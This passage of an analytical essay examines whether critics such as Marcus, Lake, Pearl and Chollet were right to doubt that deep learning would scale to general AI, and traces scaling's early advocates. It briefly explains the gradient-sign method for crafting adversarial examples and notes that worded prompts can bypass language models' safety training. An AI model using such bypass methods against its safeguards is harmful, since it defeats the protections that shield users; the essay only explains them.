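| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
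| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

In the first test, one network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the rest right. Lake and Baroni stressed that this was a powerful form of generalisation.

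The result for "jump" matters most for Marcus's argument. The networks had been trained on "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", and had learned that "jump" means JUMP, yet they almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. Lake and Baroni compared the lists of numbers that a network used to represent each command, using a measure of similarity on which 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means unrelated. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its closest match, "run", scored only 0.15. Because "jump" had appeared in a different pattern of sentences, the network had not learned that it was the same sort of word. The networks did better with "turn left" because they had seen its action in context, in commands such as "walk left".

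Adding a few combinations with "jump" to the training data gradually raised the networks' score on the remaining combinations, from 38.3 per cent with 8 added to 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many examples, whereas a person who grasps the rule would need none.

A small translation experiment gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni taught an English-to-French network the sentence "I am daxy", which contains an invented word, and tested it on eight variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated only one correctly, but it got all eight right when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions.

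Later work confirmed the failure but also raised questions about the test. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the same researchers and a colleague tested recurrent networks on new combinations of words the networks knew from other commands, such as "jump around right", and the networks still did not learn the rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that convolutional networks did better but made unsystematic errors, which suggested that they had not mastered any rule either. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a paper largely from Facebook's AI laboratory, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues argued that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was meant to measure. They reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models good at SCAN were not necessarily good at this, so a high SCAN score may be weaker evidence of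 generalisation than it seems.

The vocabulary was also tiny. Only three other words, "walk", "run" and "look", behaved just like "jump", which gave a model few examples from which to learn how a whole class of words behaves. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) describes a later version with 200 basic commands, built to study how the complexity of the training data affects generalisation.

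### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a network fail. A simple way to make one reverses the logic of training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes every pixel x by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the loss L:

x ← x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Many tiny changes to a picture can add up to a large change in a neuron's output. For example, if a neuron has 100,000 inputs and weights that average 0.01 in size, shifting each input by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the neuron's sum by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10, which can easily reverse its output. A person may not notice any difference in the picture.

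Marcus also collected real-world examples, including lightly defaced stop signs that networks misclassified as speed-limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle that one network misclassified as a rifle. Researchers had known of the weakness since 2013, and he wrote that four years of active work had produced no robust solution. In Robin Jia and Percy Liang's reading comprehension test, adding one distracting sentence cut the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75 to 36 per cent.

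These failures show that networks relied on different features than people do. They are weaker evidence against general AI than the SCAN results, because most of them occur only when someone designs the input. A system that an attacker can fool might still do most intellectual work well, though it would be dangerous to rely on.

### Reinforcement learning's appetite for trials

Reinforcement learning seemed the most natural way to get from systems that recognise things to systems that act, but it needed enormous amounts of practice. Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (February 2018) that the best Atari method of the time needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match typical human performance across 57 games. Most people pick up such a game within minutes. A simulated figure needed about 6,400 hours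 of processor time to learn to run over obstacles, while older control methods produced comparable movement without any training.

The results were also unreliable. Irpan trained a network ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the easiest standard tasks, changing only the random starting point, and three runs failed. The skills that networks learned were often narrow. Agents that had learned laser tag against each other played badly against opponents from another training run. Marcus cited a similar case: a program that had mastered the Atari game *Breakout* failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

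Irpan wrote that he saw no reason why deep reinforcement learning could not work given more time, and that people should ask him again in a few years. The possible remedies he listed included faster hardware, programs that learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and ordinary learning first, with reinforcement learning only as the final step. He doubted that hardware would fix everything.

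### The replies to Marcus

Deep learning researchers answered Marcus within days, mostly on Twitter. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, called Marcus's paper disappointing, complaining that it barely discussed achievements such as translation and belittled others such as ImageNet (quoted in The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*). Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) includes his further arguments that networks learn their own internal representations and that their translations were better than anything symbolic AI had ever produced. He described deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still working out.

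LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which depends on labelled examples, and said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

The success of translation supports the claim that deep learning had something to contribute, but Marcus already accepted that. He later complained in Nautilus' *Why robot brains need symbols* that LeCun had misrepresented him on this point, since he had given deep learning "some (but not infinite) credit" from 2012 onwards. Dietterich's remark about programming is a better answer to Marcus, because if researchers keep finding new parts as useful as convolution, the failures of 2018 are a poor guide to what deep learning can do.

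LeCun's charge of confusion was partly unfair, because Marcus had discussed learning without labels, including LeCun's own work on predicting the next frame of a video. Marcus expected such systems to still need a lot of data and to lack explicit variables, and he saw no progress in them towards open-ended inference. But LeCun had identified an important disagreement. Five months later, OpenAI's first GPT got most of its ability from predicting unlabelled text.

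### How far the evidence supported the doubt in 2018

There was strong evidence that the networks of the time needed too much data and generalised too narrowly. The failures were large and easy to reproduce, and several of the people reporting them worked on deep learning at Facebook or Google. Hinton told a reporter in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data. The evidence available in 2018 supported the conclusion that existing systems were far from general AI.

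The SCAN results were weaker evidence against the scaling hypothesis. Larger networks did not do better on SCAN's long sequences, where the best model had a single layer of 50 units. But the largest layers in the experiment had 400 units, and every network was trained from scratch on SCAN alone, so the experiment could not show how a network thousands of times larger would perform after training on varied text. Doubt was reasonable here mainly because nobody had shown that scaling would fix the problem.

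These objections weakened the sufficiency claim least. The remedies Lake and Baroni proposed were mostly kinds of deep learning, such as training a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn, or giving it a separate memory. Irpan's figures also showed that the amount of training needed to play Atari games was falling quickly. The 2015 version of DeepMind's method never reached typical human performance, even after 200 million frames. Within about three years, one successor had reached it in 70 million frames and the next in 18 million, or about 83 hours of play.

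These experiments on 2017 networks also came too late to explain why anyone neglected deep learning in 2010. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had made a version of the argument behind them in 1988, so a safety researcher in 2010 could have known it.

### What became of the objections

The first systems designed to solve SCAN were mostly specialised hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, the kind of system Marcus would have hoped for. Large language models then solved it without any training on the task. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored 16.7 per cent on one of SCAN's tests of new combinations with an ordinary prompt, and 99.7 per cent with newer prompting methods.

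*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains the most important of these. The prompt contains 8 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to turn commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) works through the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model breaks it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then turns these into actions in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next.

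The model's weights were the same when it scored 16.7 per cent and when it scored 99.7 per cent, so the immediate cause of the gain was the prompt. People had chosen to break the commands down, and the examples used Python's symbolic notation, so a critic could say that the researchers supplied the missing rules. But the prompt would have been useless to Lake and Baroni's networks, which could not learn a task from 22 examples in their input. That ability came from training a very large network on a great deal of text. Unlike the earlier networks, the model had also been trained on many English sentences containing "jump", from which it could have learned that the word behaves like "walk".

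The performance of models of that generation depended heavily on the prompt. *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory* (2024) gave ChatGPT 20 SCAN examples without teaching it a strategy, then tested it on ten new sequences. It got none exactly right. The test was small, and the result is weak evidence about later, much stronger models.

One of Marcus's complaints clearly no longer holds. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of a "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21. A chatbot can now take that definition from a user and work out who in a family qualifies. Marcus has conceded little, and *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* still held that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language.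 That claim is much harder to test than the one about definitions, because people disagree about what genuine understanding would look like.

Adversarial examples have been harder to fix. Training on images altered to cause errors makes networks more resistant to them, but there is still no general defence, and carefully worded prompts can bypass language models' safety training.

In reinforcement learning, opinion shifted quickly. Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler claimed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. High scores alone would not have shown this, because simulated practice is so easy to obtain that a better score need not mean more efficient learning, as Dorner (2021) warned in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. But efficiency did improve. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero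 reached typical human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, against the 83 hours that Irpan had reported for a larger set. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which was one of the remedies Irpan had listed. Such tests usually leave out the games in which rewards are hardest to find, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

He also suggested using reinforcement learning as a last step after other training, which is now standard when companies build language models. Physical tasks remain harder. A 2025 essay, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, estimates that a real robot would need more than several months to gather as many trials as a language model uses in this last step, with a person there to reset it. Methods that reuse old data can learn some tasks much faster, and one taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes.

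The complaint about learning from few examples still applies in a changed form. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples, but only after training on vastly more language than any person encounters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 100,000 times as much.

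The essay argues that most such comparisons are unfair. The child also learns from sight, sound and touch, and evolution has prepared her brain for the world. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent almost two decades learning about objects and movement. The essay cites an experiment in which people played a simple video game whose objects had been disguised, so that ladders and monsters were unrecognisable. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish it, compared with less than two when the objects looked normal.

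In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes replied that prior experience cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, a known learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He thought no existing algorithm could do this. He also pointed out that deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they receive far less sensory data. The essay's author agreed that a few ideas were still missing, but did not expect them to look very different from existing methods. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing Atari-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

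## Did general AI need reasoning, causal models and common sense that deep learning lacked?

Other critics argued that general AI requires something that deep learning lacks and that more data would not supply. This objection was more serious than the complaint that networks need too many examples, which more data might fix. If these critics were right, the scaling hypothesis was false. The sufficiency claim was also in doubt, unless a modest change to the networks could add what was missing.

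### Models of the world

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues contrasted two accounts of learning. In pattern recognition, a system finds features that predict a label or a reward. In model-building, it works out what causes what, and uses this causal model to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. They thought human learning was mostly model-building, and that the deep networks of the time mostly recognised patterns.

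They listed several ingredients of human learning that these networks lacked. One was intuitive physics. By about two months, infants expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. Another was intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. They also listed building new ideas out of familiar parts, reasoning about causes, and using earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

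They doubted that surface patterns were enough, and gave an example from intuitive psychology. One figure moves towards a box and another blocks its way. A network could learn that blocking is hostile. But if the box holds something harmful and the first figure doesn't know this, the blocker is helping. If the first figure does know and wants the thing anyway, the blocker is being paternalistic. A system that relies on visual cues needs a new exception for each case, but a person can handle all three by thinking about the figures' goals and beliefs.

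The paper also proposed a test, the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's 2015 network practised for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional gamer it was compared with, and scored less than 10 per cent as much. Improved versions reached 83 and 96 per cent of the professional's score, also after a great deal of practice. Two of the paper's authors each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

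Lake and colleagues acknowledged the usual reply, that adults bring years of experience to any game. Prior experience is a weaker answer to their point about changing the goal. A person who can play *Frostbite* can also try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. The network had learned which moves raise the score, so it would have needed retraining for each new goal.

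Lake and colleagues were more cautious than their paper's reputation as an attack on deep learning suggests. They took no position on whether engineers had to build these ingredients in or whether a network could learn them, and they expected future neural networks to have some of them. They limited their claims to AI inspired by human thought and called other approaches perfectly reasonable. They wrote that the hope that enough data, varied tasks and computing power would produce the ingredients deserved further exploration, but that they were "not sure it is a realistic one".

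Their reason was that evolution had selected among many brain structures over millions of years, while training only adjusts the weights inside a structure that engineers have fixed. This is a good reason for doubt but far from a proof. A large network with one fixed design can carry out very different computations depending on its weights, so training can achieve some of what a change of structure would, though nobody in 2016 knew how much.

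### Correlation and causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causes, claimed to have found a mathematical limit. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels:

1. Association: what does seeing X tell us about Y? Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.
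2. Intervention: what happens to Y if we change X? A shop wants to know what doubling the price would do to sales.
3. Counterfactuals: what would have happened to Y if X had been different? Joe wonders what he would earn now if he had finished college.

Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions from a higher one. For example, a hypothetical hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and its doctors gave a new drug mostly to the severe cases.

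| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 95 of 100 recovered | 360 of 400 recovered |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recovered | 40 of 100 recovered |
| All patients | 295 of 500 (59%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

A system that learned only to predict recovery from drug use would correctly report that patients who took the drug did worse. But they did worse because they were sicker to begin with. To find out what would happen if the hospital gave the drug to everyone, Pearl's method takes the recovery rate within each group z and weights it by the size of that group in the whole population:

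P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

The term do(X) means that somebody sets X rather than just observes it. With the drug, the recovery rate would be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 72.5 per cent. Without it, the rate would be 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 65 per cent, so the drug helps.

Now suppose the doctors had chosen who got the drug by lottery, and the rows record whether a patient's blood pressure was normal or dangerously high a week later. The drug then causes high blood pressure, which 400 of the 500 patients who took it had, compared with 100 of the 500 who did not. The bottom row now gives the right answer, which is that the drug does serious harm. Every number in the table is the same as before, so the hospital could not find out which story is true by collecting more data of this kind. It has to know something about how the figures came about.

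Pearl concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". He thought deep learning could help estimate the quantities in formulas for answering causal questions from messy data, but that the formulas themselves had to come from a causal model. He argued that changing the training objective would not help as long as the system only optimised some property of the data it observed.

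Pearl's mathematics is sound, but it limits deep learning only if networks learn solely from passive observations. Pearl noted that children learn about interventions through play and that planning programs learn about them by acting. The Atari networks also learned from the results of their actions, although only inside a game. Text is a less obvious source of causal knowledge. It records the results of drug trials, people's theories about what causes what, and their regrets about what they might have done. A network trained only to predict such text therefore has access to causal knowledge that people have already worked out. Pearl's argument shows that neither such a network nor a human scientist can derive new causal facts from passive observations without further assumptions, but it leaves open whether the network can answer causal questions using what people have written.

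### Programs and smooth functions

In May 2017, François Chollet, a Google engineer who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras Blog. He described a deep network as a chain of simple geometric transformations that turns one set of points into another, like uncrumpling a ball of paper. The chain has to be smooth for backpropagation to work. Chollet argued that most computer programs are not smooth transformations of this kind, or are far too complex to learn as such. He said that even sorting a list was extremely hard for a deep network to learn.

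He therefore thought that networks could achieve only "local generalization", much like the interpolation that Marcus described. He wrote that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while people could work out the physics and succeed after one or a few.

Chollet concluded that no amount of data would enable a deep network to write programs, reason scientifically or plan far ahead. For example, he said that nobody could train a model to turn descriptions of software features into code, even with millions of descriptions paired with the code that engineers had written for them.

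That prediction failed within a few years. Language models now routinely write working software from a description. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) still argued that deep networks were a poor basis for general AI, but acknowledged that systems built on GPT-4 could carry out complex programming tasks with little human help.

One likely reason for the mistake is that a language model applies its smooth transformation in a loop, not just once. It produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, which serves as a memory. In a companion post, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet had noted that recurrent networks gain some power from running in a loop, but judged them still extremely limited.

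The companion post describes the systems he thought were needed, which would search for programs and combine neural networks with loops, branches, stored variables and a growing library of reusable routines. He thought such a system might amount to general AI, and that backpropagation would train only parts of it. He therefore accepted that deep learning would contribute to general AI but not that it would be enough on its own.

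### Doubts among the leaders of deep learning

Some of the people who had done most for deep learning also doubted that it was enough, although the most famous remark is less clear than it looks. In September 2017 Axios quoted Hinton, who had become suspicious of backpropagation, as saying "My view is throw it all away and start again." Slashdot's excerpt from the article, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), includes Hinton's opinion that major progress would probably need entirely new methods, and notes that other scientists at the same conference disagreed. The remark caused a stir because, as MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* put it, "deep learning is backprop". Marcus opened his 2018 critique with another line from Hinton, about the future depending on a suspicious graduate student.

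Hinton later objected to this use of his words. Ford (2018) interviewed him in 2018 for *Architects of Intelligence* and asked what he had meant. Hinton answered that he had been talking about the brain, and that if it does not use backpropagation, whatever it does use would be an interesting candidate for AI. He said that other algorithms might well work, but that to stop using backpropagation "would be crazy".

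The correction came some months after the remark, and Ford let his interviewees revise their text, so it may make Hinton's 2017 view look neater than it was. But even as Axios reported the remark, Hinton doubted one training method, not neural networks. He told Ford that the basic premise of symbolic AI was simply wrong. His remark gives some support to people who doubted that existing methods would scale to general AI, but not to those who wanted to bring back symbols.

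Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as calling deep learning "an amazing technology" but "definitely not enough" for general AI, which he said would take another half a dozen to a dozen breakthroughs. That December he told a reporter that there was "still much further to go" and that board games were quite easy in some ways, according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis was running what Ford described as the largest and best-funded project aimed at general AI. His doubt is more credible because he had a commercial reason to promote his company's main method.

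Ford sorted his interviewees roughly by their attitude to deep learning. He counted seven as pioneers or leading practitioners, including Hassabis, and described most of the rest as agnostics or critics who would call it one tool among several. Ford chose the interviewees himself, so the proportions are poor evidence of opinion in the field. But a safety researcher who asked famous AI scientists in 2018 could easily have found serious people who thought deep learning lacked something essential.

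### Winograd schemas

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a clear test of common sense, in which machines would have to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know that a thing can't fit inside a smaller container. These pairs are called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

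At a contest in New York in 2016, the best program resolved 58 per cent of the ambiguous pronouns correctly. Guessing would have scored about 45 per cent, and the organisers required 90 per cent for the prize. A sceptic could reasonably take this as evidence that machines still had almost no common sense four years after AlexNet.

Language models improved quickly on a standard set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In 2018 two Google researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to calculate which version was more probable. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase, "the trophy is too big" should get a higher probability than "the suitcase is too big". This method got 64 per cent right. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71 per cent in February 2019. Later that year a network with extra training on many similar questions reached 90 per cent, and in 2020 GPT-3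 scored 88 per cent with no such training.

In 2022 Marcus and four colleagues, two of whom had helped Levesque develop the test, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense. Some of the questions did contain clues. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word "predators" is associated with lions regardless of the rest of the sentence. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built a larger set in 2019 and filtered out many questions of this kind. The best system at the time scored 79 per cent on the larger set, against 94 per cent for people. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5 per cent, so most of the improvement remained on a harder test.

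The gains came from the transformer, more parameters and more text. Nobody had given these networks a store of common-sense facts or a module for reasoning about containers. Scaling therefore weakened the objection about common sense more than any other objection about missing ingredients. Marcus was still confident of it in 2019, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that reading was "completely outside the current technology". He said machines did not understand that bottles contain water and that people drink it when they are thirsty. A present-day chatbot can explain this and follow a story that depends on it.

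### How the objections stand in 2026

In 2019 Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, based on his objection. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little. For five years the results supported him. GPT-3 scored zero, and in 2024 the much larger GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. But in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 76 per cent within the contest's cost limit. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

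ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with harder ones and then, in March 2026, with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal, so the test closely resembles the *Frostbite* challenge. People can solve all the games, but the best model at the launch scored 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation did not conclude that the model was a general AI.

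The critics' views have changed less than the scores have. In an undated post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet argues that language models cannot adapt to novelty except as part of a search or a similar process. A later version of his textbook, *The future of AI* (Manning), has a section called "Scale isn't all you need". In September 2026, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model was a general AI.

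Yann LeCun, who in 2018 was among Marcus's sharpest opponents, also remains unconvinced. In the same month, the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants to replace them with deep learning networks that learn to predict how the world changes, from video for example. He therefore rejects the scaling of language models, but not the claim that deep learning is sufficient.

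Hassabis's view has changed more. In 2018 he spoke of six to twelve big breakthroughs, but in an interview published by CMSWire after his 2024 Nobel Prize, he thought general AI probably needed "one or two more big breakthroughs". He mentioned continuous learning and better memory, long-term reasoning and planning. A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, adds world models to his list, including the kind of intuitive physics that Lake and colleagues had asked for. By June 2026 he was telling an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity".

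### Did the successes need new ideas?

Since 2018, companies have enlarged their networks and made at least three other changes: they train models to follow instructions, use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and let models use tools. If these changes count as the new ideas that the critics wanted, the doubters were wrong mainly about how soon such ideas would come, but if they count as modest extensions of deep learning, the doubters were wrong about the method.

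**Instruction training** begins by training the model on examples of good answers. People then rank several of the model's own answers, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to give answers that the second network predicts people will rank highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. This counts against the purest form of the scaling hypothesis, because a change in training helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size. But the central technique dates from 2017, when researchers used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and every part of it is deep learning.

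**Reinforcement learning on reasoning** gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out its working, and strengthens whatever led to correct results. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 16 to 71 per cent without enlarging the model. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language, which would bring it close to what he had asked for. OpenAI researchers described o3 as a language model with more reinforcement learning. Chollet had written in *The future of deep learning* in 2017 that his critique applied to reinforcement learning too, and that the form of the training loop was "not fundamentally important", so a model that learned to reason through such a loop is a counterexample to his critique. Such a model supports him only if engineers added the search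 from outside.

**Tool use** is the critics' strongest case. A model given a long calculation can write a short Python program, run it and read the result. Python, which is two decades older than AlexNet, has the explicit variables and rules that Marcus wanted to combine with neural networks. In July 2025 he published the essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He has a point, since the complete system is a hybrid. But the network determines when to write a program and what to put in it, and it learned to do so by ordinary training, without anyone having to invent a new way of combining symbols with neural networks.

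Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad help to separate these explanations. In 2024 DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with hybrid systems that worked in formal languages and used software to check each step. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language, and OpenAI said that its model had used no tools. The symbolic part was therefore unnecessary, at least for this kind of reasoning.

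The 37-percentage-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores is evidence for the other side. Both tests used the same network, and only the software around it differed. People designed that software, so a critic can fairly say that it did not come from scaling. A defender can answer that software for managing a model's working memory is the sort of incremental improvement that the sufficiency claim always allowed.

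Most of the additions, then, were extensions of methods researchers had by 2018, applied to much larger networks. This is evidence against the claim that networks needed built-in causal models, rules or physics before they could program, reason or use common sense. It counts less against Lake and colleagues, who had left open whether networks could learn the ingredients they proposed. It also counts little against the weaker doubt that enlarging the networks of 2016 would be enough, because laboratories did have to change how they trained and used networks.

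Continual learning could still change this conclusion. A person who starts a new job gets better at it for years, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed between training runs, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit into its notes or the text it is currently processing. The claim that deep learning is sufficient will look even stronger if a new training schedule fixes this. If the solution is instead a kind of memory that backpropagation cannot train, the people who said in 2016 that something was missing will have been right about at least one component.

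## Who expected scaling to work, and on what evidence?

Most experts doubted that larger networks would be enough for general AI, but a few people thought computing power would matter most. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen, names five of them: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Jacob Cannell, who wrote on the web forum LessWrong, was another. The statements these six made before 2019 differ a good deal.

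### Cheaper computers

Moravec based his argument on computer hardware. An essay quoted on the blog New Savanna traces the argument back to 1976, and in 1998 *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* estimated the computing power required. Moravec thought the retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

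Moravec also explained AI's slow start, writing that researchers had "marked time" for 30 of the field's first 50 years because their computers had barely improved. He expected supercomputers to reach the necessary power earlier, but thought their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations.

Moravec's claim was about timing and had little to do with deep learning. He based his estimate on hand-written vision programs, and someone who expected general AI to run on logical rules could have accepted every step of his argument. His hardware forecast was good, since a high-end gaming graphics card of the early 2020s performs nearly 100 trillion operations a second. But his estimate covered the computing power needed to run a brain and left out the computation needed to train a network. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By Moravec's figure, a human brain would need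 about 100 years to perform that many, yet GPT-3 was still far from general AI.

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He based this partly on the falling price of computation and partly on neuroscience, which he thought was starting to explain how the brain learns. He therefore made both the timing claim and the contribution claim, but he expected researchers to need ideas from the brain as well as larger machines. His reliance on neuroscience has held up less well than his dates, because the transformer drew little from that field.

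### The brain as a working example

The oldest argument for neural networks is that people are intelligent and their brains are networks of neurons, so some neural network can be intelligent. This doesn't show that training can produce such a network. Evolution may have given the brain a structure that training could never find, as Lake and colleagues suspected.

Cannell tried to close this gap in mid-2015 with *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which contrasted two theories. In one, evolution has equipped the brain with many specialised programs, such as those for recognising faces or managing fear. In the other, which he favoured, the brain starts with a general learning method, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns nearly everything else.

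Cannell's best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the brain area that normally handles sound, and that area learned to process vision, though less well than the normal visual area. Some blind people have learned to navigate by listening to the echoes of clicks, and brain scans show that they use regions that normally handle sight. Cannell reasoned that if one piece of brain can learn either job, the data matters more than any built-in program.

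He then estimated how much hardware a network the size of the brain would need. A single graphics chip could train a network with about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections, and he put the brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. By either measure, the network would need about 10,000 chips, which a large organisation could afford. He concluded that general AI "could be surprisingly close".

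In a comment under the essay, a reader objected that damage to particular brain regions often causes lasting, specific disabilities, such as an inability to recognise faces, which a general learner should be able to work around. The reader also said that people in every period claim the brain works like the most fashionable AI technique, and raised the common objection that deep networks needed far more data than people do. Cannell answered that damaged hardware loses whatever it has learned, and that people can often relearn after a stroke.

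The ferret experiment supports Cannell's view of the outer layer of the brain, but it doesn't show that backpropagation can do what the brain does. He came closer to publicly stating the scaling hypothesis than anyone else on this list. He wrote that simple designs combined with general learning were a path to general AI, "and perhaps the only viable path". He expected new architectures to matter much less than computation and content, but he still thought a system would need something like the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, to route information between its parts.

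### Large networks that kept winning

Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Amodei had seen first-hand what happened when networks grew. In 2010 Schmidhuber and three colleagues in Switzerland trained ordinary networks of up to nine hidden layers to read handwritten digits. They ran backpropagation, by then decades old, on a graphics card and trained on many slightly distorted copies of the images. The error rate of 0.35 per cent was a record, and the team credited it to size and speed rather than to any new idea. But the result covered only digits, and when Schmidhuber wrote about general AI, he also relied on mathematical theories of ideal problem-solvers and on programs that seek out novelty. He is therefore better described as an early and confident holder of the contribution claim.

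Sutskever, then at Google, gave a more general argument at the main machine-learning conference in December 2014. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, so in a tenth of a second the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row. A network with ten layers should therefore be able to do anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second. He told the audience that with a big enough network and dataset, "success is guaranteed".

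Sutskever's 2014 argument was a scaling hypothesis for quick perception. Many useful skills, such as recognising a face or a spoken word, take no more than a tenth of a second, but general AI also needs slower ones, such as proving a theorem. He went further in November 2018 and addressed timing, telling another conference that people should take the possibility of general AI in the near term seriously.

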